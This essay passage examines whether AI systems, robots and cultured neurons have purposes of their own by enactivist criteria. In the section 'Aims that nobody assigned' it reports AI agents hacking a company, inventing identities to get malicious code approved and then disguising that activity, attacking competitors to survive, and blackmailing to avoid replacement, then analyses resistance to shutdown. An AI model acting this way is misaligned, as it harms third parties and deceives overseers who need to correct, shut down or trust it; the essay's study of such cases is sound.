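Attempts to express autonomy in the mathematics of the free energy principle have had partial success. A large Markov blanket around many smaller ones can represent a cell and its components, but it can also represent a beach and its pebbles, which isn't an autonomous system. Coupling, in which two processes influence each other, doesn't capture what it means for one process to enable another, because coupled processes can also disrupt each other.

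The model makes precariousness too strong. If one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive very improbable inputs, which pushes them towards collapse as well, and the failure spreads through the whole network. Real networks can have backups, so a cell that loses one of two enzymes that do the same job may carry on with the other. Van Es and Kirchhoff accept that they have reproduced only a limited form of autonomy.

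### Levin's scale of persuadability

The biologist Michael Levin has a more practical reason for putting simple machines on the scale. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he ranks systems on an "axis of persuadability", according to which kind of intervention changes their behaviour most efficiently. Someone has to alter a mechanical clock's parts to change what it does, but can change what a thermostat does by resetting its target, without knowing how the mechanism works. A trainer can change an animal's behaviour with rewards and punishments, and people also respond to reasons.

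Levin treats a system's place on this axis as a question for experiment. One of his main examples is the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head or tail. When researchers briefly disrupted the electrical communication between a fragment's cells, the fragment could grow a head at each end. When they cut these worms again, the pieces still grew two heads, although their genes had not changed. Levin interprets the disruption as resetting the body's target shape, much as one resets a thermostat.

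He rejects a sharp line partly because every person develops gradually from a single cell, and every species evolved through small steps. But as with the origin of language, gradual development doesn't rule out a difference in kind. He also points out that engineers can combine living tissue and machinery in many ways. These hybrids are a better argument against an exact line, because they could be borderline cases under almost any rule. But borderline cases between organisms and thermostats wouldn't show that the two differ only in degree.

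Levin's approach handles pebbles better than the free energy principle does. Describing a pebble as pursuing a goal doesn't help anyone predict or control it beyond what ordinary physics allows, whereas describing a thermostat that way lets us predict that turning the dial will change the temperature of the room.

Levin takes the fact that resetting the thermostat's dial works as a reason to think the thermostat has a target. Enactivists see a reason to deny that the target is the thermostat's own, since someone else sets it. Both could be right, because a system can be directed at an outcome that doesn't matter to it. Levin's scale removes the line at life for purposiveness in general, but it doesn't identify which systems have purposes of their own.

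The drawback of his criterion is that a system's rank depends partly on the tools available to whoever wants to change it. If surgeons learned to rewire brains as easily and precisely as a watchmaker adjusts a clock, giving someone reasons might no longer be the most efficient way to change what they do, but the person wouldn't have lost any purposes. Persuadability is useful evidence about how a system is organized, but it isn't the same as having purposes.

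### Purposes from a history of selection

Selected-effects theories, which trace a heart's purpose to what earlier hearts did, don't require a system to maintain itself. Kirchhoff and Froese discuss Hutto and Myin's version, which denies that a thermometer is directed at anything because it lacks the right natural history. But if any kind of selection counts, the account could extend to artificial neural networks. Training repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors on a task, so the network has the connections it does because of their effects. It might therefore have purposes without being alive, while the first living thing, which had no ancestors, would have had none. Kirchhoff and Froese object that selected-effects theories make purposes depend too much on the past. If the first cell divided into identical copies and only some survived, the survivors might count as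 selected and the others not. They also ask how many generations it takes before a function counts as selected. A defender can accept that this number is vague, and can exclude trained networks by restricting the account to natural selection. But that restriction needs a reason, because evolution and training both preserve features because of their effects.

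## How present AI systems fare against the conditions

The argument for a line at life rests on four questions about any system: whether it produces its own parts, whether it would run down without its own activity, whether the norm by which it succeeds or fails comes from its own persistence, and whether it regulates itself by that norm.

A strict enactivist requires a yes to all four questions. Someone who thinks, like Wheeler, that autonomy in any material is enough can be more lenient about the first question and count processes or habits as parts. The last five rows of the table list experimental systems, most of them attempts to build in something that ordinary machines lack.

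| System | Produces its own parts? | Runs down without its own activity? | Norm from its own persistence? | Regulates itself by that norm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, according to enactivists | Yes |
| Household thermostat | No | No | No, someone turns the dial | No, it regulates a room by someone else's norm |
| Language model | No | No | No, developers and users supply it | No |
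| Long-running AI agent | No, though it writes notes and tools for itself | No | No, it comes from the task | Only where keeping going helps with the task |
| Robot that guards its battery | No | It stops, but stays intact | In part, since its activity depends on its charge | Yes, through a rule that designers wrote |
| Simulated robot with self-adjusting neurons | No | No | No, the designer chose the neurons' normal range | No, it keeps to the designer's range |
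| Image classifier whose mistakes impair its learning | No | No | No, researchers chose what harms it | No, it protects its learning by their rule |
| AI agent that has to cover its costs | Only some text files and code | It stops, but its files remain | In part, through a budget that researchers set | To a limited extent |
| Robot that takes on parts | No, it attaches ready-made ones | No | No | No |
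| Cultured neurons playing a video game | The cells do | The cells do | Yes for staying alive, no for the game | The cells do, but playing well doesn't keep them alive |

Enactivists hold that only a precarious, self-producing system has a norm that comes from its own persistence, so for them a "no" in either of the first two columns means a "no" in the third. The "in part" entries come from judging the norm separately from the first two conditions. A robot with a battery, like the thermostat in the Arctic hut, makes none of its parts but still depends on regulating successfully.

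### Language models

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word. A program picks a word, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers train the network by comparing its predictions with real text and adjusting its millions or billions of internal settings, called weights, to reduce the error. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of what it writes.

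Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, assess these systems in detail from an enactivist standpoint. They grant that on some theories language models are agents. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, a model that reads a rain forecast and recommends an umbrella seems to qualify. The philosopher Luciano Floridi credits such systems with agency but not intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros find this too liberal, because a system's output can merely happen, as when the wind blows a person down the street.

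Their own test uses the three criteria of Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde that Thompson applied to robots. The criteria are individuality (sustaining oneself as a distinct system), normativity (having norms that follow from sustaining oneself) and interactional asymmetry (being the main source of one's exchanges with the surroundings, and adjusting them by those norms). Each is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

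A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all of these conditions, since it makes itself and steers by what it needs to keep doing so. The last condition is needed to exclude cases like a nurse looking after a hospital patient, where the care serves the patient's own norms but is not the patient's action.

A language model fails the test of individuality because people build and maintain it, and nothing it writes helps keep it in existence. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say what the agent would be. The trained network is a fixed set of operations applied to any input, the text it processes changes with every conversation, and the hardware works the same way whatever it computes.

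None of these candidates would deteriorate if the model did nothing. The weights can sit unused on a disk for years. A conversation stops when the user leaves, but the user can resume it from the transcript a year later, and the model's reply will be much the same as if a second had passed.

The model also fails on normativity. The error measure that shapes it comes from engineers, and nothing it does puts it at risk. Barandiaran and Almendros support this by observing that a model can often find the mistakes in its answer when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This evidence is weaker now that developers train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps and check them, since these models often correct themselves mid-answer. But the main argument still holds, because checking an answer is different from setting the standard for it, just as a chess program can detect its own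 blunders without having set the goal of the game.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models only partly fail the condition of interactional asymmetry. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt and keeps no memory of it. They compare it with the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and depends on notes and photographs. However, every word the model writes becomes part of its next input, so its output affects what it does later. Engineers have increased this effect by adding external memory, planning, self-criticism, tools such as web browsers, and exchanges with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a model with these additions is no longer purely reactive, but they deny that it is a genuine agent because it lacks individuality and norms of its own.

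They also explain why the output looks purposeful. Models learn from text full of people pursuing ends, in recipes, plans and arguments. A model that reproduces these patterns writes steps that lead to a goal, so they call it "purpose-structured". Later training keeps its output within limits that people find acceptable, so they also call it "purpose-bounded". They liken the result to a library that talks. The steps in a cookery book lead to a cake, but the book has no stake in whether anyone bakes it. A language model can also change the recipe for a cook who has run out of eggs, but on their view this doesn't give it a stake in the cake either.

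This verdict supports a threshold at life less than it seems to. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a network of habits can also individuate itself and give rise to norms, so metabolism isn't the only possible basis. Their example, though, is a human philosopher, who also has a metabolism. They think some demanding forms of embodiment may stay out of reach for systems like today's, but they expect that changes to present designs could bring such systems closer to living action. They suggest that the lack of self-made norms may be a useful safety feature, because a system that could create its own norms could also revolt.

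### How far agents pursue goals

Engineers use "agent" more loosely, for a language model that a program runs in a loop with access to tools. Asked to repair software, such an agent runs the tests, checks which ones failed, changes the code and reruns the tests. This behavior is goal-directed by the 1943 standard. If one approach doesn't work, the agent tries another, so within a single task it also does much of what Perry required of an animal that learns.

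METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how difficult a task AI agents can complete. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the agent is predicted to complete half the time. An agent using the 2025 model GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and sometimes completed the rest.

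By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for the existing tests. That month METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's next results, from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

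The same update found weaknesses in judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's own figures for everyday research are similarly uneven. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* says that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing software to serve models.

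A time horizon of a week measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent works alone, and agents usually finish much sooner than people do. A longer horizon doesn't change any of the answers in the table, because an agent can go from hour-long tasks to week-long ones without making any of its own parts or having anything to lose if it fails. The horizon shows how well a system reaches a goal, while the four questions are about where the goal comes from. A bacterium would score zero on METR's tasks, but enactivists don't think that counts against its having purposes.

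### Aims that nobody assigned

AI agents don't always keep to the goals that people give them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of the company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026, pursuing an aim that nobody had assigned. An aim that doesn't come from a designer or user can seem as if it must be the system's own.

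Many unassigned aims are means to assigned ones. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls these instrumental goals, meaning unprogrammed goals that help a system reach its programmed ones. Fourie cites anecdotal evidence of them from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. While pursuing its goal for the test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model researched the people who maintained some software, invented several identities and tried to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

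An instrumental goal is worth pursuing only because it serves another goal. A chess program may sacrifice its queen without anyone telling it to, but the sacrifice is good only because it helps to win, and the programmers made winning the goal. By the enactivists' standard, neither sacrificing the queen nor winning is the program's own goal.

Self-protective aims are a harder case because they seem to have the right content. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier simulation by Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami in which language-model agents short of resources sometimes put their own survival ahead of their assigned task, even attacking competitors. It also cites Anthropic research in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

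Suppose an agent resists being switched off because it hasn't finished a report. A bacterium swims and feeds to stay in existence, whereas this agent tries to stay in existence to finish the report. An experimenter could test this explanation by convincing the agent that a replacement will finish the report equally well. If the agent then stops resisting, it was resisting for the sake of the report.

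If the agent keeps resisting, its self-protection isn't just a means to that task, but it may still be continuing a pattern from its training data, which includes an enormous amount of writing in which people and fictional machines try to survive. Developers could perhaps train the tendency away and leave the agent running as well as before, whereas nobody could remove a cell's dependence on energy and leave the cell intact.

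This answer shows that the tendency doesn't arise from the agent's need to maintain itself, but it is less convincing as a reason to say that the aim belongs to someone else. People also pick up aims from books and from one another, and can lose them without dying. Enactivists count such aims as the person's own because they belong to a network of habits and commitments that keeps itself going. If an agent's aims supported one another in a similar way, and would fade unless it acted on them, the difference between its aims and a person's would be much harder to state. No current agent clearly has such a network, since its aims depend on stored weights and text that stay the same when it does nothing. A selected-effects theorist might already count those aims as the agent's own because of how training produced them.

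### Judging oneself by someone else's standard

A system that constantly evaluates its own behaviour may still be using someone else's standard. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) compares types of AI by whether they constantly evaluate their own behaviour and whose standard they use. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

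A program that learns to label photographs from human examples neither evaluates its own work nor sets the standard for it. A controller such as a thermostat tracks how far it is from a target from moment to moment, but someone else chooses the target. A reinforcement learner can evaluate a whole course of behaviour by its results, including delayed ones. But its standard is a reward function, a rule for awarding points, which a designer normally provides.

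Suppose that a robot gets 10 points for reaching its charger and loses 1 point for every metre it travels. If the charger is 4 metres away, the robot gets 10 − 4 = 6 points for going there. At 12 metres the total would be −2, so the robot does better by staying where it is and getting 0. It learns to stay there even if its battery is about to run out. The robot evaluates its options correctly by the points it would get, but those points don't depend on whether it can keep running.

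Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the systems that do neither, arguing that the models imitate human text and need outside signals to evaluate their output. This description leaves out much of current practice, since developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. But the rewards still come from the developers, or from other models that the developers use as judges. Rafiee and Sutton conclude that even methods that reward curiosity or let a system find its own goals haven't produced norms that arise from the system's own organization.

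They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and suggest battery charge, hardware condition or learned competence as candidates. Battery charge is the weakest of these. A robot that returns to its dock when its charge falls to 20 per cent protects its own ability to act, which a household thermostat does not do. But someone can change the 20 per cent setting, and if the battery runs flat, the robot is undamaged and somebody can recharge it.

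The condition of the hardware is a better candidate, because damage lasts. A robot that noticed a worn bearing and replaced it would be keeping its body in existence as well as in operation. Competence is the most interesting case. Networks that keep learning tend to overwrite old skills with new ones, so a skill may survive only if the system keeps practising it. Such a skill resembles the self-sustaining habits that some enactivists have proposed as a source of norms. But it is precarious only while the network is learning, and if an engineer freezes the weights, it will last without practice.

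### Designing machines with something at stake

In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), Froese and Ziemke tried to turn the enactivist criticism into advice for engineers. Their two principles are that an artificial agent should generate its own identity as a system at some level of description, and that it should actively regulate its interaction with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability.

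Under the principles, a norm that an engineer writes into a program belongs to the engineer, not the system. The engineer therefore can't directly build a system with its own norms, and can only create conditions in which one might form.

A simulation Di Paolo published in 2000 shows how close earlier work had come. He gave a simulated robot artificial neurons that each had a normal range of activity. If a neuron's activity left that range, its connections changed until it returned. He then used an evolutionary search to find robots that approached lights while their neurons stayed within range. When he swapped their left and right sensors, which had never happened during the search, robots that at first moved away from the lights could eventually approach them again.

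The robot regulates itself in a way that helps it perform a task under conditions nobody prepared it for. But Di Paolo chose the normal range for its neurons, and the robot would go on existing as before even if they never returned to that range. It therefore meets something like the second principle but not the first.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making vulnerable robots from soft materials with sensors throughout, so that a machine could register threats to its body and act to stay within the conditions it needs. They hoped this would give machines something like feelings, but they had not built such a robot.

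With Hartmut Neven, they later tested part of the idea in *Need is all you need* (2022). Their neural network classified images, such as handwritten digits, and what it classified altered its learning rate. Recognizing images correctly therefore helped it protect its ability to learn. The network adapted better than ordinary ones when the researchers kept changing which labels went with which images, and the benefit was greatest when the labels changed fastest.

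So making a system vulnerable to its own mistakes can help it perform well, but that doesn't show that the mistakes are bad for the system. The researchers decided which images would raise or lower the learning rate, and could have reversed the rule without changing what the network needs to exist.

### Agents that have to earn their keep

OpenLife, which began running in 2026, is a more ambitious attempt. Masumori and colleagues released six language-model agents onto the internet with no assigned task. Each had long-term memory, tools, online accounts and a budget from which the system deducted the cost of every call to the language model. An agent that ran out of money counted as dead. The researchers call this a metabolism and say it gives the agents a norm of persistence.

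The agents could also change some of what shaped their behaviour. Each time an agent wakes, the program gives the underlying model text files describing who the agent is and how it should act, and the agent can rewrite these files. A background process can build skills the agent lacks. The researchers describe the rewriting as a limited loop in which the agent reconstructs itself. The loop covers only text and code, since other people make the model and the computers it runs on.

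The budget did affect the run. At first the program woke an agent called sami every five minutes, and on some nights sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers then lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. When posting in bulk attracted little response, agents tried writing fewer, more distinctive pieces. About 79 days into the run, sami published a collection of its essays, and a stranger bought a copy for $5.

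But the agents never supported themselves. They began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to continue before it ran out. On 9 May the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. The book sale would pay for a third of a day at that rate. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents' design and an internet that makes it very hard for a program to earn money. They also observe that a model good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the ones that would help it persist.

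The clearest change in behaviour, a steep rise in self-initiated messages, may be due to a change in the agents' instructions. The software on which the researchers built OpenLife came with instructions telling the agent that it was a personal assistant, had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April, before the rise, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own. Their measure is also generous, because it counts any message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, even though a scheduled timer was still waking the agents.

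Over several weeks, the text that the agents wrote on their own became easier to tell apart by agent, although their conversation did not. This is some evidence that different histories made them different, but not that they are individuals in Barandiaran and Almendros's sense, since two rivers also become more distinct as they cut their own valleys. Masumori and colleagues don't claim closure or autopoiesis for the agents.

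### Whether a budget is a viability boundary

The arithmetic of such a budget is the same as that of a cell's energy store. An agent that has $600, spends $20 a day and earns nothing will have

*B*(*t*) = 600 − 20*t*

dollars after *t* days and will reach zero in 30. If it notices after 10 days and cuts its spending to $10 a day, its remaining $400 will last another 40 days. That looks like adaptivity, because the agent detects a tendency towards a limit and slows it down.

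The $15 allowance changed the agents' supply but left the boundary at zero, so it doesn't prove that the limit was only a rule, even though the researchers changed the terms when the agents were about to run out. A biologist can also rescue a starving bacterium by adding sugar to the dish, and that doesn't make the bacterium's viability boundary any less real.

A better test is what happens when a system runs out of energy or money. A cell without energy stops because its reactions can't continue, whereas an OpenLife agent without money stops because the researchers decided that a balance of zero would mean death. The computers would run just as well if the researchers deleted that rule and paid the bill.

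Researchers could make the limit less artificial by giving an agent its own account with a computing company and refusing to pay its debts. If the agent couldn't pay, the company would cut it off, whatever the researchers had written. But all the agent's files would remain, and it could resume as soon as somebody paid. A frozen embryo can also stop and start again, so being able to resume doesn't alone rule out precariousness. But an embryo at body temperature soon decays if its activity stops, whereas the agent's files last in the conditions in which it normally runs.

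In OpenLife, the budget an agent must earn therefore limits what the agent can do, but the agent's existence doesn't depend on it. The budget would come closer to being a condition of existence if it paid for repairs that kept the agent from falling apart. For example, an agent might store itself on disks that wear out, and use its income to buy new disks and hire technicians to install them. If it earned too little, it would physically decay. It would still have designers, but so does a bacterium with a synthetic genome, and the bacterium's need for food is still its own. An enactivist could object that the technicians and factories do all the producing. That objection has some force, though organisms also depend on things they don't make, and the objection would be weaker if machines under the agent's control did the work.

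### Robots that take on parts

Robots have begun to add to their own bodies, at least in a laboratory. In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and their colleagues describe bar-shaped modules that can lengthen, shorten and connect to each other with magnets at their ends. A single module can crawl, and several can join into flat shapes that can fold themselves into three-dimensional robots. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot picked up an extra module and used it like a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster downhill.

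The researchers call this metabolism because a robot can take in material, grow and discard broken parts. It is metabolism only in a limited sense, since the robot just connects factory-made modules, each complete with battery and motor. A cell also takes in ready-made molecules, but it converts much of what it absorbs into different components.

The robot isn't precarious as a whole either. Its modules don't need one another to stay in working order, so they survive separately when it comes apart. A more precarious version might have modules that wore out quickly and that only the assembled robot could repair. That robot would have to keep finding and fixing parts to exist. Unless purposes require life itself, it would be wrong to deny it purposes merely because it was made of plastic and metal.

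### Living neurons with an imposed task

Unlike the parts of most AI systems, cultured neurons are alive, but their task comes from outside. Brett Kagan and colleagues grew human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*, 2022). Signals to the neurons indicated where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a predictable burst of stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss.

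The cultures' rallies got longer within minutes of play, and this didn't happen without the feedback. The researchers used Friston's free energy principle to explain the result, proposing that the cells changed their activity to make their input more predictable. Their use of the word "sentience" was controversial. They meant responsiveness to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require feeling anything.

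Each neuron in the culture produces its own components and would soon die if it stopped, so if living cells have purposes, these neurons do. But keeping the ball in play isn't one of those purposes, because an incubator keeps the cells warm and the researchers supply nutrients however well the culture plays.

One could object that the cells have a norm of their own, to avoid unpredictable input, and that the researchers use it to impose a task, much as a trainer gets a dog to fetch a stick by offering a biscuit that matters to the dog. But a dog's hunger is tied to its survival, and nobody has shown that neurons on a chip depend on predictable input in a similar way. The change in their activity may simply be how networks of neurons respond to different patterns of stimulation.

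The system that plays Pong has living cells as parts, but that doesn't make winning a goal of its own. This is a problem for the suggestion that living parts give a system its own purposes. Living parts might still be necessary for such purposes, but anyone who claims this has to explain what they contribute other than the goal.

### Consciousness is a separate question

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on life. He doubts that the right computation would be enough for consciousness whatever carries it out, as people who expect conscious AI usually assume. One reason is that brains don't separate their program from their material as computers do. An engineer can move software to a new machine, but what a neuron does is bound up with how it keeps itself alive.

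The rest of Seth's case comes from his theory of experience. He thinks that perception consists of the brain's best guesses about what is causing its sensory signals. Some of these guesses are about the body, including its heartbeat and chemistry, and help keep the body within survivable limits. On his view, emotions and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells, and he finds no level at which living matter stops being important and a program could take over. He presents the conclusion as plausible rather than proven.

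Even if Seth is right about people, it doesn't follow that every conscious system must be alive. His account explains why human experience is so concerned with the body's survival. Someone could accept that and still ask whether a non-living machine that regulated its own precarious body might have experiences too. Wheeler raised the same difficulty about autopoiesis, and here it applies to feeling.

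Seth's claim is also about consciousness, while the threshold is about having purposes. Enactivists can credit a bacterium with purposes but no feeling, and a machine could in principle also have purposes without feeling. So even if Seth is right that no computer will ever be conscious, some non-living system might still have purposes of its own.

His conclusion would exclude such systems only if we also assume that nothing can have purposes of its own without being conscious. On that assumption, no language model or robot could have purposes of its own without being alive. But if bacteria feel nothing, they would have no purposes either, and purposes would begin somewhere among conscious animals.
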